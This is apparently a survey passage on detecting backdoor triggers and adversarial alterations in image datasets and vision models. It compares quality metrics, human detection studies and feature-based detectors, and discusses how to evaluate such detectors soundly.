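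Some of the SSIM values Abad and colleagues report don't fit the settings they describe. Their 3×3 corner patch would touch at most 64 of the 4,096 standard 11×11 windows in a 64×64 Tiny ImageNet picture. Even if each of those windows scored −1, the mean would be 0.969, but they report 0.937. They also report 0.252 on CIFAR-10 for triggers that change no pixel by more than 8 grey levels. With the usual constants, a change that small can't push the product of the contrast and pattern terms below 0.29, and the brightness term matters only in very dark areas. Liu and colleagues found an average SSIM of 0.957 for PGD adversarial examples under the same limit. Abad and colleagues probably used different settings or calculated SSIM differently, so their scores are safer to compare with one another than with those in other papers.

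Abad and colleagues' score for the warp on CIFAR-10 falls between Yin and colleagues' 0.773 and Tajalli and colleagues' 0.978.

An SSIM score of 0.999 also needs checking, because its meaning depends on which images were compared. A 224×224 photograph with a 3×3 patch in the corner would score at least that much against the original, because few SSIM windows overlap the patch. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2022) reports values of 0.999 too, but they compare the picture that a backdoored image generator produced with the picture the attacker wanted. A high value there means that the attack worked, and does not measure how visible the trigger is.

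### What people notice

Liu and colleagues tested whether such scores predict what people see. They implemented 20 attacks, ten that target finished models and ten that plant backdoors, and calculated 24 metrics for each. They sent questionnaires to computer science students at three institutions and received 1,526 responses with 30,369 judgements. They had planned to use paid online workers, but in a trial the workers marked identical image pairs and completely different pairs as different about equally often.

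Each questionnaire had 20 images or pairs of images. One version showed each image beside its original and asked whether the two looked identical. Another began with three clean images from the same dataset and asked which of the images that followed looked suspicious. The last version gave no reference images.

| What viewers could compare with | Altered images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
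| The original | 75.9% | 5.2% |
| Three clean images from the dataset | 62.2% | 12.5% |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% |

In the last two rows, viewers without references caught more altered images than viewers with them, but also flagged almost twice as many clean ones. The gap between the two rates was 49.7 percentage points with references and 44.2 without, so viewers without references were more suspicious and slightly worse at telling altered images from clean ones. Liu and colleagues cite the higher detection rate to conclude that these viewers are not the weakest inspectors, but that rate doesn't account for the clean images they flagged.

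How often viewers spotted a trigger depended heavily on its type. They flagged about nine in ten images with a patch in all three versions of the test. They flagged the Instagram-style filter in 98.6% of side-by-side comparisons, but in only 33% to 39% of cases when they couldn't see the original. The warp was hardest to see. With three clean images for reference, viewers flagged 17.8% of warped images, not much more than the 12.5% of clean images they flagged by mistake.

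The next table gives the absolute rank correlation between some of the metrics and these detection rates across the attacks. The team calculated every metric against the original image, even for the questionnaires in which viewers didn't see the original.

| Metric | Viewers saw the original | Three clean images | No reference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Angle between colours (SAM) | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
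| PSNR | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| SSIM | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Visual information fidelity (VIF) | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Feature similarity (FSIM) | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Eleven of the 24 metrics had a correlation above 0.7 when the original image was in view, but none did when it was not. The share of changed pixels was not a useful guide in any version, because a patch is conspicuous even though it changes few pixels. The correlations are based on only 23 attack settings, so the small differences between SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS mean little.

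The metrics tracked human detection much better for attacks that spread faint noise over the whole image. When viewers had three clean images for reference, detection rates had a correlation of 0.77 with SSIM and 0.80 with PSNR. The correlations were weak for patches and for changes such as filters and warps. The BadNets patch and PGD noise have almost the same SSIM (0.953 and 0.957), although people find patches much easier to spot than noise.

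### Quality features on poisoned images

A direct test of quality features would calculate them for clean and poisoned training images, set a threshold and count the errors. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, comes close to this. It compares clean and poisoned images using SSIM, the no-reference metric BRISQUE and scores from CLIP, a model that relates images to text. It also uses the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares two collections of images by their features in a neural network. An earlier version of the paper lists the datasets as CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

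The differences were small in most cases. The main exceptions were Input-Aware, whose trigger is often plainly visible, and an attack called LF, which restricts its trigger to low frequencies but doesn't limit the trigger's strength.

The researchers did not build a detector from these scores, and a small average difference is not enough to tell whether one would work, because that also depends on how much scores vary among clean images. BRISQUE is hard to use on CIFAR-10 images because it has to estimate its statistics from 1,024 pixels and then from a half-size copy with 256.

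FID needs a collection of poisoned images, so it can't flag a single one. The benchmark also compares the poisoned images with clean ones from the target class. If the attacker has relabelled dogs and ships as aeroplanes, the FID will be high even without a trigger.

Quality features may work better on some triggers than these averages suggest. Kherchouche and colleagues' image statistics worked well on adversarial examples in CIFAR-10, and a noise-like trigger of similar strength might leave similar traces. But their classifier was trained on altered examples, which a defender facing an unknown trigger doesn't have. If the features come from a learned quality model, the attacker may also have planted a backdoor in that model, which Yu and colleagues showed is possible.

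Detectors can also search an image's frequency patterns for triggers, but a faint trigger can escape this search too. *Checkerboard* (2026) tested its own trigger against FREAK, a detector built for high-frequency triggers. On CIFAR-10, the trigger was so faint that the scores of clean and poisoned images overlapped substantially. This test covers only one attack and one detector, so it is weak evidence about frequency methods in general.

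### Why wrong labels leave no trace in a pixel score

In a standard BadNets attack, the most obvious clue is often the wrong label. A person who finds a dog in the aeroplane folder will notice it even if they overlook the trigger patch in the corner. A quality metric takes only pixels as input, so moving the dog from one folder to the other changes neither its BRISQUE score nor its SSIM against any given comparison image.

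A program that checks labels would also find honest mistakes. Liu and colleagues cite an average label error rate of 3.3% across ten datasets. At that rate, a collection of 50,000 images would have 1,650 mislabeled images, compared with 500 poisoned ones at a poisoning rate of 1%. However, honest mistakes tend to be spread over many classes, while a standard attack puts all its wrong labels in one class.

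Clean-label attacks alter images that already belong to the target class, so the labels don't reveal the attack. The model can classify those images correctly without the trigger, so the attacker has to make the trigger prominent enough that the model learns it anyway. Liu and colleagues tested clean-label attacks and found that viewers could easily spot them, with or without reference images.

### Examining the trained model

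Some detectors use a model's response to an image. *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (2023) describes one that finds the smallest set of pixels needed to support the model's prediction. If a few pixels are enough, the image is suspicious. *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023) combines five scores, four of which depend on exchanging regions between the suspect image and clean ones. Those four can be very weak when the trigger is spread over the whole image. Whole-image quality metrics are instead weak at detecting small patches, because averaging hides them.

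Other detectors use the model's internal features, the lists of numbers it computes for each image. One of the older methods is "spectral signatures". The name refers to the spectrum of the learned features, not of the image's spatial frequencies, as *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) explains.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, screen training images with such features. They train a model on the suspect dataset, backdoor included, and collect about 30 trusted images per class. For each suspect image, they find the closest weighted average of trusted images with the same label, subtract it from the image, and keep the remainder.

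An example with two features shows why this helps. Suppose two trusted cat images have features (2, 0) and (6, 0), and two poisoned images labelled "cat" have (3, 3) and (5, 3). The closest weighted averages of the trusted images are (3, 0) and (5, 0), so both poisoned images leave a remainder of (0, 3). A clean cat image at (6, 0) leaves no remainder, even though it is 2 away from the class average of (4, 0). The subtraction removes the ordinary variation among cats and leaves the shift that the poisoned images share.

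The program estimates the shared shift in each class and selects the classes where it is unusually strong. In those classes, it flags images whose remainders point far enough in the direction of the shared shift, using a threshold set from the trusted images. An image's label determines which trusted images the program uses.

Yang and colleagues tested twelve attacks and eight other detectors. The table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results, showing first the share of poisoned images caught and then the share of clean images flagged. Beatrix checks for unusual statistics in a model's features. Confusion Training adds deliberately mislabelled clean images during training, so that the model learns ordinary images poorly but still learns the trigger.

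| Trigger | Beatrix | Confusion Training | SCR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patch (BadNets) | 62.4% / 3.9% | 95.2% / 4.0% | 98.2% / 1.0% |
| Blended picture | 96.2% / 4.7% | 100% / 1.0% | 100% / 1.1% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 58.4% / 4.6% | 96.8% / 3.2% | 99.9% / 1.4% |
| Fewer colour levels (BPP) | 98.4% / 4.1% | 0% / 1.6% | 100% / 0.6% |
| Pattern that varies by image (SSBA) | 87.9% / 3.2% | 98.2% / 1.9% | 100% / 1.4% |

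SCR flagged at least 98% of poisoned images in every test. When the model was retrained without the flagged images, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time on average. SCR flagged no images in clean datasets.

Low overall false positive rates can hide a large loss of clean images from the target class. On CIFAR-100, SCR flagged an average of 0.43% of the clean images, or roughly 210. If nearly all came from the target class, which has 500 clean images, the defender would lose about two fifths of that class. SCR flagged 56% of clean images when the team applied the second step to every class, which is consistent with a loss that large. After retraining, accuracy on the target class was 86.3%, compared with 89.9% when the team removed exactly the poisoned images.

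The main comparison included only attacks that worked more than 80% of the time, and it assumed a single target class. None of the twelve triggers was a uniform colour shift like the one Jiang and colleagues designed, which the older spectral-signature method failed to detect.

### Checking inputs and whole models

If someone else trained the model, the defender may never see the training images. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) checks each image as it arrives at a trained model. At every layer of the network, it sorts a small set of clean images by their distance from the new image and records the rank of the closest one from the predicted class.

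For a real cat, a clean cat image should be near the top of the list at every layer. If a trigger makes the model label a dog as "cat", the first clean cat might rank 14th at an early layer and reach first place only near the final layer. If even the nearest clean cat is unusually far away, the program assigns the worst possible rank. It flags images whose sequence of ranks across the layers doesn't resemble those of clean images.

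With five clean images per class, the average AUROC was 0.967 on CIFAR-10, 0.958 on road signs and 0.892 on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was above 0.95 for only five of the nine attacks, although Le and colleagues describe their scores as above 0.95 in almost all cases. It was 0.917 for the warp attack and 0.921 for the blended-picture attack.

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tests a model for a backdoor but doesn't identify any poisoned images. For each class, the program searches for a faint pattern that makes the model assign unrelated images to that class. If it finds such a pattern much more easily for one class than for the others, the model probably has a backdoor. The program correctly classified 47 of 50 models, all versions of CLIP adapted to a new task by prompt tuning.

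These methods require different things from the defender:

| Method | What it checks | Clean images | Access to a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM against the original | One image | The same image before alteration | None |
| Distance from normal image statistics, as in NIQE | One image | A collection of clean photographs | None |
| Classifier trained on quality features | One image | Many, plus examples with triggers | None |
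| SCR | Training images | About 30 per class | A model trained on the suspect data |
| TED++ | Images sent to a model | 2 to 20 per class | Full |
| CLIP-Inspector | A whole model | About 1,000, unlabelled and unrelated | Full |

Some model checks need less access. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes one that needs a model's raw predictions but not its weights, though the check also requires a few clean images and the number of objects of each class in the training data.

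Only the classifier trained on quality features needs examples of a trigger, and it may fail on a different one. Even a detector that recognized the original trigger perfectly could miss later attacks on the same model. Abad and colleagues searched for other patterns that activate an existing backdoor. On CIFAR-10, a repair method reduced the original triggers' success rates to 9–21%, but the new patterns still worked 74–87% of the time.

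## Testing a detector and reading its results

A detector's published error rates apply to the images, attacks and threshold used in one experiment. Whether they hold for other images depends largely on choices the researchers made before running the experiment.

### Matching the test to the defender

A test should give the detector only the information the defender will have, which rarely includes the original images. The test plan should therefore state how many clean images the defender has, whether they have examples of the attack or know the model's resizing method, and how much of the model they can inspect.

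The plan should also state how strong the attack is. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) compares methods for finding backdoored models, using a low poisoning rate to make the task hard. The papers that introduced the rival methods used much higher rates and reported much better detection. When the researchers raised the rate to 10%, one older method reached 98% accuracy for the WaNet warp and 66% for a trigger that reduces the number of colour levels.

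### Keeping related images together

Researchers often make several altered versions of each photograph. Suppose each photograph has four, and a program randomly assigns 80% of all images to training and 20% to testing. For an altered image in the test set, the chance that the other three versions are also in the test set is 0.2³, or 0.8%. More than 99% of the altered test images would therefore have at least one other altered version of the same photograph in the training set.

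Putting versions of the same photograph in both the training and test sets is a form of data leakage. A classifier can score well by recognizing a photograph it has already seen with the same label, without learning anything about the alteration. Leakage can also lower the score if the training set has only the clean version of a photograph and the test set has only an altered one, because a classifier that recognizes the photograph may label it clean.

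The remedy is to assign originals, not individual images, to training or testing, and to keep every version with its original. When nobody knows which images are related, a program can look for near-duplicates. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs of data-centre hardware, gives each image a 64-bit fingerprint and groups images whose fingerprints differ from a central image's in at most 6 bits. It measures leakage as

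$$L=\frac{\text{test images with a group member in the training set}}{\text{all test images}}$$

A random split gave a leakage rate of 0.75, while assigning whole groups gave 0. Fingerprints can miss a heavily cropped copy, so researchers who make their own altered images should record which original each one came from.

A second dataset used for testing may still contain images that the detector was trained on. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found images shared between datasets and between the training and test parts of a single dataset. It recommends removing the shared images from the training set or, if that is impossible, from the test set.

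Setting the threshold, choosing metrics and deciding when to stop training also require data, none of which should come from the test set. *Learning to Verify* (2026) divided its training images into four separate parts and kept the official test set for the final evaluation. *Digital Image Forgery Detection Using Transfer Learning* (2026) randomly split 12,614 authentic and tampered images 80:20, then used part of the test set to decide when to stop training. The paper acknowledges that this may have biased its results.

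Reporting the best of several test scores overstates a detector's accuracy, and this bias can be large when a team tries many settings. If 20 versions of a detector all guess at random, and the team tests each on a separate balanced set of 100 images, the best version will score about 59% on average. On a fresh test set, that version would score about 50%.

### Adding harmless processing

A test also needs clean and manipulated images affected by ordinary compression, resizing, blurring and noise. The threshold has to stay the same for all of them, because a user won't know how an incoming image has been processed.

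*Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) did this for detectors of generated images. The table gives three detectors' balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the share of clean images accepted. CuRe is the paper's own method.

| JPEG quality | DDA | GAPL | CuRe |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 85.00% | 91.30% | 92.80% |
| 70 | 77.23% | 85.78% | 92.74% |
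| 50 | 74.17% | 81.87% | 91.72% |
| 30 | 70.53% | 74.68% | 90.43% |

GAPL and CuRe look almost equally good at quality 100, but GAPL's balanced accuracy falls by 16.6 percentage points at quality 30. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on real and generated images, so those two rates fell by a combined 33 points. GAPL may have missed more generated images, wrongly flagged more real ones, or both. These errors affect users differently, so a test should report both rates at each setting.

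*DailyBench* (2026) provides a set of controls: JPEG compression at qualities of 50, 75 and 90, and Gaussian blur with standard deviations of 1, 3 and 5. Tests of a detector based on quality metrics should also include resizing and noise, since both change the metrics directly.

File formats can distort these tests. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) examines a detector that passes a suspect picture through the encoder and decoder of an image generator, then compares the output with the original picture using LPIPS, a quality metric. Generated pictures usually change less than real ones.

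The 800 real photographs came from JPEG files and the 700 generated pictures from PNG files, which lose no detail. Compressing all of them at quality 50 seemed to help the detector, raising its AUROC from 0.740 to 0.762. Zhou and Wang attribute this to the formats, because further compression at first did less damage to the real photographs. When they repeated the test after saving every image at quality 95, the increase shrank by half, and almost all of the rest came from one generator, BigGAN.

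On images that were not compressed further, the correction changed the AUROC by at most about 0.01. A researcher who checked only that figure would not have noticed that the conclusion about compression was unreliable.

The metric's settings mattered more. Replacing the neural network inside LPIPS raised the AUROC from 0.740 to 0.825. With the new network, resizing images before scoring them gave an AUROC of 0.911 on BigGAN, while scoring them at their original resolution gave 0.528. Two papers could therefore report very different results for what appears to be the same detector.

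### Reporting each attack separately

An average over several kinds of manipulation can hide a complete failure on one of them. Zhou and Wang also tested a detector that adds noise to an image and measures how much a network's features change. Its overall AUROC was 0.692, but individual generators ranged from 0.408 to 0.931. The AUROC was below 0.5 for two of the seven generators, so the detector tended to rank real photographs as more suspicious than images from those generators. Adding less noise raised the AUROC above 0.5 for both.

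The training data should exclude some attacks and at least one source of images entirely. In draft plans for forensic guidelines, NIST calls for training detectors on older fakes and testing them on both older and newer ones. It also calls for realistic evidence, such as low-quality surveillance footage and files that social media sites have compressed. NIST cites a 45–50% drop in detection performance from academic tests to operational use. The UK government's *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats*, published in February 2026, announces a framework for testing detectors against fraud, impersonation and other real threats. These efforts concern deepfakes, but the same gap between test images and real ones affects detectors of poisoned images.

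For each attack, the most useful figure is the true positive rate at a low false positive rate chosen in advance. AUROC is a good supplement but can't replace it. If clean and manipulated scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 50% of manipulated images at a false positive rate of 1%, but only 22% at 0.1%.

Retraining the same detector can change its error rates. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* reports five training runs on clean CIFAR-10 images. In two runs, the detector wrongly flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images, or 3.46% and 3.00%. In the other three, it flagged none. The average of 1.3% is not close to any of the runs, so a report should give the individual results or at least their range.

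### When poisoned images are rare

Most experiments use roughly equal numbers of clean and manipulated images, but a real collection may have very few manipulated ones. Suppose that 500 of 100,000 images are poisoned, and a detector has the rates of Quiring and colleagues' best test for small hidden triggers, a true positive rate of 80.7% and a false positive rate of 1.07%. It would flag

$$500\times0.807\approx404\ \text{poisoned images},\qquad 99{,}500\times0.0107\approx1{,}065\ \text{clean images}$$

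Only about 27% of the detector's flags would be correct. On a balanced test set, with the same two error rates, almost 99% would be correct.

The detector can still be useful. It cuts the images to inspect from 100,000 to 1,469, which a reviewer could check in about 12 hours at 30 seconds each. If an image-scaling attack hides the trigger, the reviewer should look at the shrunken picture, where the trigger is visible.

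Suppose a second check confirms 90% of the flagged images that are poisoned and wrongly confirms 5% of the flagged images that are clean. The table compares this with two voting rules that Quiring and colleagues tested on the same triggers.

| Rule | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best single test | 404 | 1,065 | 27% |
| Any of the three best tests | 432 | 3,154 | 12% |
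| Majority of the three best tests | 348 | 0 | 100% |
| Best single test, then a second check | 363 | 53 | 87% |

The second check removes 95% of the false alarms and loses about 40 poisoned images. If it tended to make the same mistakes as the first test, it might confirm half of the wrongly flagged clean images, leaving 532 false alarms. Only 41% of the flags would then be correct.

A stricter threshold has a similar effect. If the detector caught 60% of the poisoned images and flagged 0.1% of the clean ones, it would produce 300 correct flags and about 100 false ones, so 75% of the flags would be correct. A looser threshold can make the detector impractical. *TED-LaST* (2025), which detects inputs that trigger a backdoor, uses a false positive rate of 5% and describes it as acceptable in practice. In this collection, that rate would produce 4,975 false alarms, and only 9% of the flags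 would be correct even if the detector caught every poisoned image.

The majority vote's perfect score needs the most caution. The vote raised no false alarms on the roughly 292 clean test images in each setup, but at 95% confidence its true false positive rate could still be as high as 1.0%. At that rate, it would flag about 1,000 clean images in the larger collection.

The rate of 1.07% is uncertain for the same reason. It represents about three images out of 292, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 3.0%. If the true positive rate stayed at 80.7%, the share of flags that are correct could be from about 12% to 66%. A tester would need about 3,000 unrelated clean images with no false alarms to show with 95% confidence that a false positive rate is below 0.1%.

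### Predicting which attacks a detector will catch

Nobody can test a detector against every possible attack. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2023) asked in *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks* whether image quality metrics could help researchers choose a representative set to test against.

One study applied ten attacks in 222 configurations to the first 100 test images of CIFAR-10. Excluding photographs that the target model already misclassified and alterations that failed to fool it left 18,062 adversarial images. The study measured how much each one differed from its original with eight quality metrics and four pixel norms: the number of changed pixels, the sum of the absolute changes, the Euclidean distance and the largest change.

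They then ran two existing detectors on every image. MagNet compares an image with a neural network's reconstruction of it. Feature Squeezing compares the model's predictions before and after simple image processing. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict from the measurements whether each detector would respond.

| Measurements | MagNet | Feature Squeezing |
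|---|---:|---:|
| Always predicting "missed" | 68.7% | 72.6% |
| Number of changed pixels | 69.5% | 73.3% |
| Best single norm (sum of changes) | 83.6% | 83.2% |
| Best single quality metric (PSNR-B) | 85.2% | 88.2% |
| All four norms | 91.2% | 91.5% |
| All eight quality metrics | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| All twelve measurements | 93.7% | 94.7% |

The first row comes from detection rates in the team's later paper, whose image counts for these ten attacks also total 18,062. It shows that the number of changed pixels was almost useless as a predictor. The quality metrics were clearly better than the best single norm, but much of that advantage came from using eight measurements instead of one. They beat the four norms combined by only 2.4 and 3.4 percentage points.

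Every image in the experiment was adversarial, so there is no false positive rate and these accuracies don't measure how well the metrics detect adversarial images. The metrics also used the true originals. A researcher who makes the attacks has the originals, so the result could help them choose which attacks to include in a test.

Versions of the same photograph almost certainly appeared in both the training and test data. The paper says only that 66% of the data went into training and doesn't mention grouping images by original. With at least 180 versions of the average photograph, an ordinary random split would put some on each side. The random forest used measurements rather than pixels, so it couldn't recognize a photograph directly, but slightly different settings of one attack can produce nearly the same measurements and the same response from a detector. Assigning all versions of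 a photograph to either training or testing would have made the test fairer, and resampling whole photographs would measure uncertainty more realistically than treating the 18,062 images as independent.

The team also trained the random forest on nine attacks and tested it on the tenth. The table shows how often its predictions were right and how many images each detector caught. The detection rates again come from the later paper.

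| Attack left out | MagNet predicted correctly | MagNet caught | Feature Squeezing predicted correctly | Feature Squeezing caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BIM | 100% | 63.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| PGD | 94.8% | 99.0% | 75.6% | 100% |
| HopSkipJump | 94.2% | 23.0% | 92.4% | 12.0% |
| Elastic Net | 93.2% | 10.0% | 95.9% | 2.3% |
| Boundary | 87.4% | 21.2% | 95.0% | 6.5% |
| ZOO | 78.0% | 5.6% | 79.0% | 3.3% |
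| NewtonFool | 75.9% | 8.2% | 74.6% | 18.3% |
| DeepFool | 66.2% | 3.1% | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| Fast gradient method | 64.0% | 5.7% | 68.2% | 4.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 40.4% | 72.5% | 31.9% | 77.6% |

The random forest's average accuracy was 79% for MagNet and 78% for Feature Squeezing, compared with 69% and 71% for always predicting "missed". The metrics therefore carried some information about unseen attacks, but the predictions were unreliable. Both detectors caught most Carlini–Wagner images, but the random forest usually predicted misses. For DeepFool, it often predicted that MagNet would catch images that MagNet missed.

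The images behind the perfect score for BIM are worth checking for duplicates. BIM and PGD are nearly the same procedure, so they may have produced almost identical images from the same photographs. Also, when an attack was left out of training, the original versions of its photographs stayed in the training set, so these results don't show how well the predictions would work on new photographs.

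In *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense* (2024), Puccetti and colleagues gave up their earlier hope that researchers could group similar attacks and test only one from each group. The paper added two attacks and a second target model. They trained a predictor on one attack at a time and scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction. This is a better measure than accuracy here because a predictor that always answers "missed" scores 0.

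The Boundary attack predicted MagNet and Feature Squeezing's responses to HopSkipJump with an average coefficient of 0.698 on the first model, but 0.23 on the second. The fast gradient method was useless for predicting responses to BIM on the first model (0.004) but fairly good on the second (0.50). Puccetti and colleagues concluded that leaving out attacks may make an evaluation less valid, even when the attacks' measured changes look similar.

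### Attackers who know the detector

Testing a detector on a fixed set of attacks measures how well it works against attackers who don't try to evade it. Once the detector is in use, attackers have a reason to study it. NIST (2025) says researchers have often published defences after weak tests that stronger attacks later broke. It cites Carlini and Wagner, who bypassed ten detectors of adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues, who bypassed 13 defences. It also cites evidence that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as building a model that resists them.

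An adaptive attacker can reverse a ranking of detectors. Someone choosing a detector based only on Quiring and colleagues' results for ordinary scaling attacks would have picked the frequency tests, although the pixel comparisons are harder to evade.

*Learning to Verify* recommends attacking each detector directly, checking that the attack stays within the stated limit on image changes, and reporting how often it succeeds. If 60 of 100 adaptive attack images pass a detector but only 25 of those also fool the model it protects, the detector's miss rate is 60% and the attack's success rate is 25%. Both figures belong in the report, along with the false positive rate at the same threshold.

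A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one. An attack may miss harmful images that exist because it can't trace the detector's calculations. Testers should therefore try several kinds of attack and check that each one works on the unprotected model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that robustness to small image changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, and that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour.

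A test should also include simple attacks. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector that sent uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, the researchers found 100 adversarial images. The attackers had mostly cropped, masked or blurred the images, without using optimization. A test that treats blur only as harmless processing would miss this kind of evasion.
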